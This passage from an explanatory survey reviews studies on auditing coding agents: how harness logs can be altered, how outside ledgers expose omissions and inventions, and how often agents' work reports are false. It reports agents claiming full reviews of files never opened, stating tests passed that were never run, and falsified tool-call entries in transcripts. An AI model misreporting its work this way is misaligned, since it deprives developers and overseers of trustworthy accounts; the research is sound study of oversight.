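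The two percentages from Santos-Grueiro's study don't establish that provenance protects packages either. Only 17.5% of attacked packages had earlier evidence of origin, while 43% of the sampled npm packages had provenance. But the census of attacks goes back to April 2023, when few packages could have had provenance, and the samples cover packages that release often. The study also deliberately excludes attackers who control a project's workflow, as TanStack's did.

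Attacks are also more likely to be reported when the attacker makes a mistake. The TanStack attacker broke the tests, and the xz backdoor slowed logins. Nobody knows how many quieter attacks remain undiscovered, and even known ones can be missing from the databases that researchers use to count attacks. When CloudSEK published its findings on dforge-mcp, 11 days after the malicious release, neither of the two main public databases had an advisory for it.

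Honest mistakes in code rarely appear in these records. If the faulty rate limiter let too many orders through, the shop might write an internal report about the outage, but no malware database would list the bug.

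## Experiments on checking an agent's log

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed. In an experiment, researchers falsify the records themselves, so they know which are false and can count how many a check misses. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the logs that harnesses write about coding agents. The name comes from the courtroom rule against using a statement made outside court as proof of what it asserts.

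The experiments used fourteen bug-fixing tasks and five open-source harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Eight tasks recreate faults from production incidents in small new repositories, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each harness attempted every task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes a run, which gave 140 primary runs. A second set of 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro. A third used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, first for 84 runs on three of the harnesses and later for 56 runs on the other two. A sandbox around each harness separately recorded the traffic to the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed.

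### The logs of sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None had an append-only log, protected by hashes or signatures, that an outsider could check against something the harness did not write. Three had an append-only audit log that a reader could use only by trusting the harness, and the other thirteen had no such log. In normal operation, fourteen of the frameworks either kept no lasting session record or rewrote or deleted the one they kept.

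Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring in three separate passes and had to quote the relevant file and lines each time. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no framework with such a log. People checked some other parts of the audit, but not these sixteen verdicts. The audit leaves out Claude Code, whose source is not public.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Auditable Agents* (2026). Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes, so the signed session records that Kainan and Hershman propose would improve on current practice. But a log that only the harness signed would not have passed the audit, because an outsider would still have nothing to compare it with.

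### What a reader can conclude from a log

Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro served as examiners. Each received a run's log and two files written by the benchmark: the failing test's output from before the run and the final diff. The examiner had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the bug the agent had worked on and quote evidence for its answers. A program then found each quotation and determined who had written that passage.

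| Primary runs | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the bug from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Named the bug from the log and the two files | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Citations that the examiner called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Citations that were corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Citations to material that the harness did not write | 22% | 16% | 16% |

The logs were clearly useful for diagnosis. Claude did as well with the log alone as with the log and the two extra files, but its accuracy was 64% with only the two files. The accuracy figures may be somewhat high because models graded the answers. Of 25 sampled answers based on a log, the models marked 18 correct and human graders marked 12 correct.

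"Corroborated" is a weak standard. A passage meets it by being something other than the agent's own words, such as test output recorded by the harness, even though the harness could have falsified that output. Even by this standard, all three examiners overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model how well the evidence supports its conclusion should expect an overconfident answer.

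The last row of the table reflects the study's design more than the examiners' choices, since only the two benchmark files could count. Those files were good evidence about the bug, and 49% to 70% of the citations about it pointed to them. The share was 2% to 9% for the steps the agent took in between, because almost everything a reader could learn about how the run went came from the harness.

### Spotting an altered log

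Dai and colleagues next made altered copies of 115 logs, deleting, rewriting or inventing one entry in each. They asked the three models whether each copy had been altered, and also asked twenty people, three per copy. The readers also judged the 115 unaltered originals, without seeing the two versions together.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
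| Claude | 56 (49%) | 6 (5%) | 50 |
| Gemini | 98 (85%) | 48 (42%) | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 56 (49%) | 23 (20%) | 33 |
| Human panel, by majority | 42 (37%) | 11 (10%) | 31 |

The difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matters because a reader who raises many alarms will catch some altered logs by luck. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading the detection rate alone can be. A model judged customer-support runs after seeing only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because it saw the same text as for the clean runs, which it flagged equally often.

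By this measure, Claude and Gemini were equally good at telling altered logs from clean ones, but Gemini flagged logs more readily. Claude's flags would therefore be right more often. If 50 of a company's 1,000 logs had been altered, then at the rates in the table Claude would flag about 24 of those and 50 clean ones, so about a third of its flags would be right. Gemini would flag about 43 altered logs and 400 clean ones, so only about a tenth of its flags would be right. However, Gemini would miss only about 7 altered logs, while Claude would miss about 26.

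Claude's result also depends on how the researchers made the alterations, and cruder ones would probably be easier to detect. They revised their editing program until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered versions side by side, could no longer identify the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek still identified it 61% of the time.

### False entries in a sealed log

A hash chain is much better than any of these readers at exposing later edits, provided that somebody else holds the latest digest. It cannot expose a log that was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying aider for 28 further runs. In 14 of them, aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a closing paragraph, not written by the model, in which the agent appeared to report that it had rerun the whole test suite and every test had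 passed. The hash chain over aider's log verified in all 28 runs, as expected from the proof that integrity does not establish completeness.

Claude quoted the invented paragraph in all 14 of its accounts of those runs, though it correctly labelled it as the agent's own words. When the researchers asked directly whether the log was a faithful account, Claude said no all 14 times and pointed to the paragraph, whose claim had no matching test output in the log. Claude did much worse with the omissions. It called 7 of the 14 logs with omissions unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. A reader can notice an invented claim when it clashes with the rest of the log, but a missing reply may leave nothing to notice.

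False entries may also come from sources other than the harness. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found falsified tool-call entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. All the falsifications were small in scale.

### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

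As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record, which they call a ledger, kept outside the harness. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy. The proxy's log supplies the ledger with the model's replies, the arguments of its tool calls and, in the later experiments, the tool outputs that the harness sends back. The sandbox adds records of which programs ran and which files changed. The accounts that write to the ledger can add rows but cannot change or delete them. A hash chain links the rows, and an outside service timestamps the latest digest.

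An auditor then compares the two records in both directions. If L is the set of messages and tool-call texts in the ledger and R is the set in the harness's log, the auditor computes

L ∖ R, the items that passed through the proxy but are missing from the log, and

R ∖ L, the items in the log that never passed through the proxy.

Comparing the ledger with the log reveals omissions, which are entries found only in the ledger, and inventions, which are entries found only in the log. A rewritten entry can show up as both, because its original text is only in the ledger and its new text is only in the log. In the 28 aider runs, the comparison found all fourteen omissions and all fourteen inventions.

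Others have proposed related checks. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes requiring that the side effects observed during a run match the approved actions in its log one to one, but only sketches how to test this. *HANSARD* (2026) describes outside witnesses that number their entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. *Hearsay* adds measurements of how well such a comparison works.

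Real logs do not match a ledger perfectly, even when nobody has falsified them. For instance, a harness may record the output of the last tool call and then stop without sending it to the model, so that item is in R but not in L. The researchers therefore wrote a rule for reading each harness's log format and a short list of exemptions for harmless mismatches. How impressive the results are depends on when they wrote the rules and exemptions.

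| Runs behind the altered logs | Alterations reported | Clean logs wrongly flagged | When the rules were written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 of 115 | 52 of 95, with no exemptions | While studying these logs |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 | Mostly before, with some exemptions added afterwards |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 | Before the first run |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 | Before the first run |

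The 98 in the first row comes from comparing each altered log with a clean copy of the same run, which a real auditor would not have. The single false alarm for the DeepSeek runs is the count with every exemption applied. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs.

The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence, because the researchers could not have tuned the rules to those logs. However, they later had to correct one scoring script that had misread opencode's database and counted only 3 of 8 omissions. Once the script decoded the file properly, the comparison found all 8.

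A very lenient comparison would also raise no false alarms, so the researchers checked 199 clean logs against the ledger of an unrelated run. The comparison flagged all 199, versus one with the right ledger.

They also gave DeepSeek the rules and the ledger entries and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 logs without being detected. The comparison caught all 65 entries that contained new text but missed all 35 that repeated something the model had really said, because it checks only whether an item occurs somewhere in the ledger. A dishonest harness could therefore repeat a true "all tests pass" from early in a session after a later failure. The researchers tightened the rule after the first 50 attempts, and the new version caught all 50 in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs, where the original rule had flagged none.

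### Gaps that nobody planted

Dai and colleagues ran the same comparisons on 365 unaltered logs. Most mismatches were bookkeeping differences, but 33 logs (9%) had missing or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader.

SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33. When a model asked for several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the response, asked again and left the rejected calls out of its saved log. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the logs were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent. SWE-agent had rejected at least 35 of the 37, so the omissions would matter little to a reader who only wanted to know what happened to the code, but they would mislead someone investigating what the model had tried to do.

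The 9% is not a good estimate for agent logs in general, because the rate varies widely between harnesses. It was 31 of 84 for SWE-agent and 2 of 281 for the other four combined. But the result shows that a log can be incomplete without dishonesty, because a programmer chose not to keep rejected responses.

### Who vouches for the ledger?

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that two distinct sources are not necessarily independent. In the primary runs, for example, the harness had access to the same database account that wrote the ledger, and nothing forced it to use the proxy. A dishonest harness could therefore have inserted false rows or contacted the model directly. None of the five did so, but the ledger could not have proved that.

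For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed both routes by using separate database accounts and a network that let the harness reach only the proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy. They also repeated the 28 aider runs under these conditions and got the same results.

Anyone relying on the ledger still has to trust the organisation that operates it and the harness, because that organisation owns the database and can remove its protections. The shop with the faulty rate limiter could use a ledger to check a harness bought from a vendor. A customer who distrusted the shop would gain much less, because the shop could falsify both records.

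The model's provider could supply a third copy. OpenAI returned its stored version of all 708 calls from the first three harnesses, and every one matched the proxy's log exactly. For the other two harnesses, which receive replies as a continuous stream, OpenAI returned only 426 of 584 calls. A provider's copy would be strong evidence against a dishonest operator, but weaker evidence in a dispute about the provider's own conduct.

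The ledger's contents also depend on where the observers are placed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a monitor that watches only shell commands misses the files that an agent reads and edits with its built-in tools. If the harness falsifies a test result before sending it to the model and writes the same false result in its log, a proxy won't reveal the falsification, because its copy will match the log.

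Dai and colleagues tested this case by modifying mini-swe-agent to report the task's failing test as passed, both to the model and in the log. The false report occurred in 11 of 14 runs. They checked the log against the sandbox's record of each program's exit code, which shows whether a test run failed. The exit codes contradicted the log in all 11 of those runs and in none of 14 ordinary runs. An auditor therefore needs evidence from the operating system as well as from the proxy.

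Overhead probably isn't the main obstacle to using the ledger, which took about 230 lines of code, plus the rules for each log format. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. It is less certain that the results carry over to other kinds of work, because the runs lasted at most seven minutes and each altered log contained a single change. The researchers modified only one harness, aider, to omit or invent entries while running, and its sessions consisted of one exchange with the user. Nobody tested a harness designed to get around the proxy. Sessions that last for hours and involve several agents would give a harness many more events to omit and genuine sentences to reuse.

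### Accurate logs of failed fixes

Neither comparison tests the code. In 16 of the 140 primary runs, the test the agent was supposed to fix still failed at the end. For the logs of failed runs, Claude's citations were corroborated 67% of the time, about the same as the 69% for successful runs.

A false log can also accompany working code. In the 14 mini-swe-agent runs set up to report false test results, the agent fixed the bug 12 times, so at least nine runs had both a false log and a working fix. In the two runs where the fix failed, the ledger seems to have made the judgement of one examiner, Claude, worse. Claude correctly said that the bug remained when it had only the log, but said that the agent had fixed it when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but Claude may have taken proof that a message had been sent as proof that the message was true.

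In the primary runs, access to the ledger changed each examiner's rate of naming the right bug by at most about two percentage points. It did change the evidence they cited, as the share of citations to material that the harness had not written rose by 12 points for Claude and by 5 for the other two. A ledger is therefore more useful to a program that compares the two records than to a model that only reads it.

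A ledger would have helped with the rate limiter if the agent had tested it with four server processes, seen 400 requests go through and abandoned the attempt, and the harness had then lost those log entries. The first comparison would have found the missing entries, and the developer would have learned that the limit failed. In the original example, the agent never ran that test, so its log and the ledger would match in both directions while the service still admitted 400 requests a minute.

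## How accurate agents' reports of their own work are

A signature on a work report shows at most that the agent made the claims in it, so the report's value depends on how often such claims are true. In several studies from 2026, the share of true claims ranged from almost all to less than half.

### Claims to have read every file

Some of an agent's claims about its work can be checked without judging code. For example, the agent's log shows whether it opened a file it reports having read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested claims of this kind with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. Three involve code, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, and two involve documents. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, and the agent must write a one-page brief that includes the scope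 of its review. Each of the eight commercial models tested could have read every file, because all the files for a task fit in the model's context window.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report an overclaim if its account of what the agent did or how much it completed contradicts evidence already available to the agent. They also planted one to four defects in each task's files and counted how many the reports missed.

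| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs produced a misleading report, meaning one that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 modules of the payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of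 them.

Someone who receives a signed report doesn't know which row of the table it belongs in, so the most useful number for them is the share of claimed full reviews that were actually full. That share is at most 47%, because there were 775 such claims and only 366 agents opened every file.

The measure of coverage is lenient, so the true share is probably lower. A file counts as opened if the agent, or a subagent it started, received even one line that appears in no other file. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after reading 57% of their lines, and the benchmark counted this as full coverage. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

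A program measured coverage, but the model Claude Opus 4.8 judged what the reports claimed about coverage. The model received the report and the lists of opened and unopened files, but not the rest of the log. When Smyth and colleagues repeated the judging eight times, the verdict was the same every time for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap in coverage, and both count as misleading. But repeating the judging would not reveal a mistake that the model made every time.

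Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so the false claim doesn't itself cause the misses. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the errors were hard to spot. But their readers knew the review was incomplete.

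In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not make reporting more honest. Requiring subagents still reduced the total number of misleading reports from about 276 to about 183.

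These rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but did not test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

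### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in agents' reports to developers with the session's records up to that point. The agents wrote these reports during ordinary work. They come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers chose to install a logging tool. Yang and colleagues took at most one report from each of 500 random sessions, which left 435 usable reports.

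The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had more than one. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. Claims they could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so the true figure may be higher. They describe the percentage as a finding about these reports, not an estimate for the whole collection.

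Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3%. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed the branch to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages. Unchallenged claims may have a different mix of errors, since users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation.

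Provenance would help with a few of these errors. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but its health check was for an older commit. A record tying the health check to a commit's digest would have exposed the mismatch. However, only 12 of the 339 claims attributed one version's work or results to another. In most of the rest, the agent inferred too much from work it had done.

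*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's session its report covers. Across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The figure is low partly because each claim in a report could match only one action. "I updated the tests" would count as one action even if it summarised twenty edits. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which could cover at most 7% of those actions.

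They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. This finding is more troubling for anyone who reads only the report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model check claims against the logs, but they did not use it to estimate a rate of false claims because the check failed validation. On a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One claim the human rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. By the model's verdicts, 35.3% of claims were unsupported. That is close to Yang and colleagues' 37.24% but does not support it, because it counts claims rather than reports and comes from the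 check that failed.

The studies by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich and by Yang and colleagues are not independent evidence, because both draw on SWE-chat. The developers whose sessions are in SWE-chat are early adopters who work in public, and Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed. A larger study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, overlaps with both. It combines SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from another source, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from its annotations.

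Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Because this is a share of objections, it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are inaccurate. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common.

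### Why the rates differ

Of these studies, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, sets the strictest standard of proof for a false report. Wang and colleagues counted a final report as unsupported only if the agent's own actions, files or feedback contradicted it. They found 6 unsupported reports among 42 on building a new agent and 3 among 19 on optimising an existing one. All nine were among the 40 reports in which the agent claimed to have finished, so about 22% of those were unsupported. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

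These figures greatly understate how much of the work fell short, because failing a hidden test did not make a report unsupported. The best coding agent averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on hidden tests of the new agents it built. Some unsupported claims relied on tests of a different version of the code from the one delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both example cases, although it had never run that version. If a signed test record had included the tested file's digest, the digest would not have matched the delivered file.

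The agents that these coding agents modified also made false claims when they ran. In the tasks to add features to existing products, 13 of the 33 delivered agents reported at least one outcome that contradicted their own logs or stored data.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the outcomes by rerunning the grading program on work the agents had saved from 97 professional tasks. Confirmed false claims of completion ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found no concrete defect behind 29 of Sonnet's 55 false claims. Typically, the agent had reported that all checks passed when its own numbers were below the required level. On a second benchmark, the newer versions of two models made fewer false claims than their predecessors, though the drop was clear for only one.

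*AutoformBench* (2026) found that agents correctly reported whether they had succeeded in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, or 99.66%. The agents were translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. All ten errors were false claims of success. Accuracy was probably high because agents only had to report whether they had solved the problem, and an agent can run Lean's checker before it answers.

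The report on the faulty rate limiter, which nothing in the agent's log contradicted, shows how much depends on the definition.

| Study | A report counts as false if | Result | Would the rate limiter's report count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | It claims a full review, but the agent left files unopened | 35.9% of runs | No, and nothing in the log contradicts it |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's own records contradict it | 9 of 61 reports (15%) | No |
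| Yang and colleagues | A claim contradicts the records or goes beyond them | 37.24% of reports | Probably, because the agent tested only one process |
| Sediqin and colleagues | It claims success, but the work fails when graded again | 17 to 55 of 97 tasks, depending on the model | Yes, if the grader ran four processes |
| *AutoformBench* | It claims success, but an independent check rejects the work | 10 of 2,969 reports (0.3%) | Yes, if the check ran four processes |

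The rate of false claims also depends on the denominator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false claims of completion in 75.8% of failures on a benchmark of everyday app tasks. Because that percentage counts only failures, an agent that rarely fails could have the same percentage and still make very few false claims. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes that studies state their denominators and report inconclusive cases separately.

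When deciding how far to trust signed reports, a company can't substitute these rates for measurements of its own agents on its own tasks. Admissions of failure probably deserve more trust than claims of success, because every false report in *AgentSWE* and *AutoformBench* favoured the agent.

### Detecting false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the session's records. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error found in the challenged claims. They report a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports.

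F1 combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the detector's alarms that are right, and recall, R, is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For unfaithful claims, the detector's precision was 90.93% and its recall was 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, which keeps the more common class from dominating the result. About four fifths of the claims were faithful, so a detector that labeled every claim faithful would be right about 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 44%.

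Based on the published rates, about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 420 of them, missed about 60 and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims. When given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model missed nearly 200 and reached a macro-F1 of 80.42%. Of the two methods, only FaithDetector caught an agent's false claim that a list had infinite scrolling, when the code loaded more entries only if the user pressed a button.

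FaithDetector is accurate enough to help a reviewer decide which claims to check first. It is less suitable as an automatic gate, because some false claims would get through and its accuracy was measured against the researchers' own labels, which may share its errors. Agents might also learn to evade it if developers used its verdicts in training. It also relies on the session log, so an altered or incomplete log could mislead it.

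### Reports and code can fail separately

An agent can write faulty code and still report on it accurately. In one *AgentSWE* task, GPT-5.6 Sol modified OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The task required that messages arriving after a job's cancellation change nothing, but in a test the modified OpenHands accepted 80 such messages and changed its stored data each time. GPT-5.6 Sol's report acknowledged this fault.

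Conversely, an agent can write correct code and report its work falsely. Suppose another agent fixes the shop's rate limiter by keeping the count in a database that all four server processes share. The limit now works, but the agent reports that it tested the service with four processes when it ran no test. A perfect detector of false reports would flag this agent and clear the one that left the fault in OpenHands.

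## How people and rules treat attribution as assurance

People rarely check a signature themselves. They decide how far to trust the code from a badge, an author's name, or the knowledge that a required approval is in place. Experiments with web pages, images and code suggest that people often infer more from such signals than is justified, although the size of the error varies a lot with the setting.

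### The browser padlock

For many years browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The padlock meant that outsiders could not read or alter the site's traffic with the browser, not that its owner was honest. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes Google's Chrome team as saying that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also display the padlock.

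In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon in the address bar. They rated the shop, then rated it again after seeing Chrome's panel of connection details.

| Address bar | Would probably continue with an order | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Of those, would continue | The same people, after seeing the details |
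|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 94% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% | 78% |

The padlock raised the share of people willing to buy from the shop by more than 20 percentage points, even though the shop was the same in every picture. When the respondents later chose from a list of possible meanings for the padlock, 11% chose only a secure connection, 59% chose a secure connection along with other meanings, and 30% chose only other meanings, such as protection from phishing.

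The last column is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to fix such misreadings with a fuller explanation. The panel reassured most of the people who had been put off. Its description of the connection as secure was correct, but gave them no more reason to trust the shop than the padlock did.

The survey probably overstates the padlock's effect on real shopping, because its questions prompted people to think about trust. Even so, fewer than half mentioned the icon. The misunderstanding seems well established. Researchers writing for RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported findings consistent with Google's, and Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in September 2023.

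GitHub shows a similar signal, the word "Verified", beside correctly signed commits. The faulty rate limiter could carry that badge. A missing badge is also hard to interpret. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) explains that GitHub marks a user's unsigned commits "Unverified" if the user has turned on a setting called vigilant mode, and otherwise shows nothing. The word "Verified" is at least as easy to misread as a picture of a lock, but programmers know more about signatures than most shoppers do, so we can't use the 89% who misread the padlock to estimate how many programmers would misread the badge.

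### Provenance labels on images

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested signals much closer to software attestations. They showed 595 participants from the United States and Britain nine images and videos each in a mock Twitter feed. Participants rated how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it, on scales from 1 to 5. They then rated the same items again with an added icon, which opened a panel showing who had made and edited each one.

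The panel reduced agreement with the false claims by 0.8 to 0.9 points when the images had been combined from several sources to deceive. In these cases, the editing history was directly relevant to the claim that the image was authentic.

About half the participants saw feeds in which some panels marked the provenance as "incomplete" or "invalid". When the provenance of honest media was marked "invalid", trust fell by 1.14 points and agreement with the true claim fell by 1.24. Both drops were larger than the panel's reduction of belief in the deceptive composites. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance with the credibility of the content. Some of the drop may be reasonable, since "invalid" meant that somebody had tampered with the record, but nobody had explained the marks to the participants.

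Rating the same items twice could also have shifted the answers, whatever the panel contained. Comparing groups avoids that problem, at least for the milder mark, "incomplete". Trust in a news article with that mark fell about half a point more than trust in the same article among participants who didn't see the mark.

A reviewer who made the same mistake with code would distrust a sound security fix because a maintainer had published it by hand. Refusing to install a package with a broken signature is still sensible, because waiting usually does little harm. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and one item in the experiment shows how it could arise. It was a genuine photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano, taken from an angle that made the meteor seem to be falling in, and it came with the claim that the meteor had fallen in. A complete and valid editing history would show that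 nobody had altered the photograph, but the claim would still be false, like the claim in the rate limiter's signed work report.

### Author labels in code review

Code reviewers see a different kind of label, such as the author's name and job title, and sometimes a note about AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomly described the author as a junior or a principal engineer, and as having used AI or not.

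The engineers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when its author was supposedly junior. They judged it less secure, less readable and lower in quality. The AI label made no detectable difference to any rating or to the number of comments.

Other groups have found a penalty for AI. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but almost all of the effect came from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. Nearly 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues had a large enough sample that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size Gai and colleagues found, but they did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label.

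A job title can be a reasonable guide to quality for someone who knows nothing else about the code, but these reviewers could read it. The effect was small, and it did not change how many comments they wrote. Still, it suggests how accurate attribution could mislead reviewers. If an agent pushes the rate limiter with a principal engineer's credentials, GitHub will correctly record the engineer's account, and the reviewer may trust the code more because of an engineer who never read it.

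An AI label may also change how people read code. In Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels between participants. Reviewers looked at labelled passages longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one complex 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Many participants still said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

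Extra time might help reviewers find faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the faults planted in the files the participants found. A more promising result is that seven participants treated the prompt, which the labels included, as a requirement and checked the code against it, some looking repeatedly from one to the other. If a provenance record included the ticket, a reviewer might compare the rate limiter with it in the same way, but would still need to know how many server processes the shop runs.

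*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists provenance traces among the kinds of evidence that researchers have yet to evaluate for their effect on reviews of AI-written changes. The experiments on author labels show that attribution can shift judgement, but they don't show whether a signed record would help reviewers catch more bugs.

Coding agents can also check these signals when they install packages, and the signals can't stop a bad package unless the installer checks them. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), assistants took a step to verify a package in only 8 of 1,344 trials where a trust signal was present, and in none of the 384 where it was absent. The trials covered six research software projects, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

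### Following an agent's steps

A fuller record to inspect might help people more than a badge. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such records in three studies of twelve people each. The agent browsed the web for its users, who could follow its steps through text and screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only half of those users noticed. On another task, a participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

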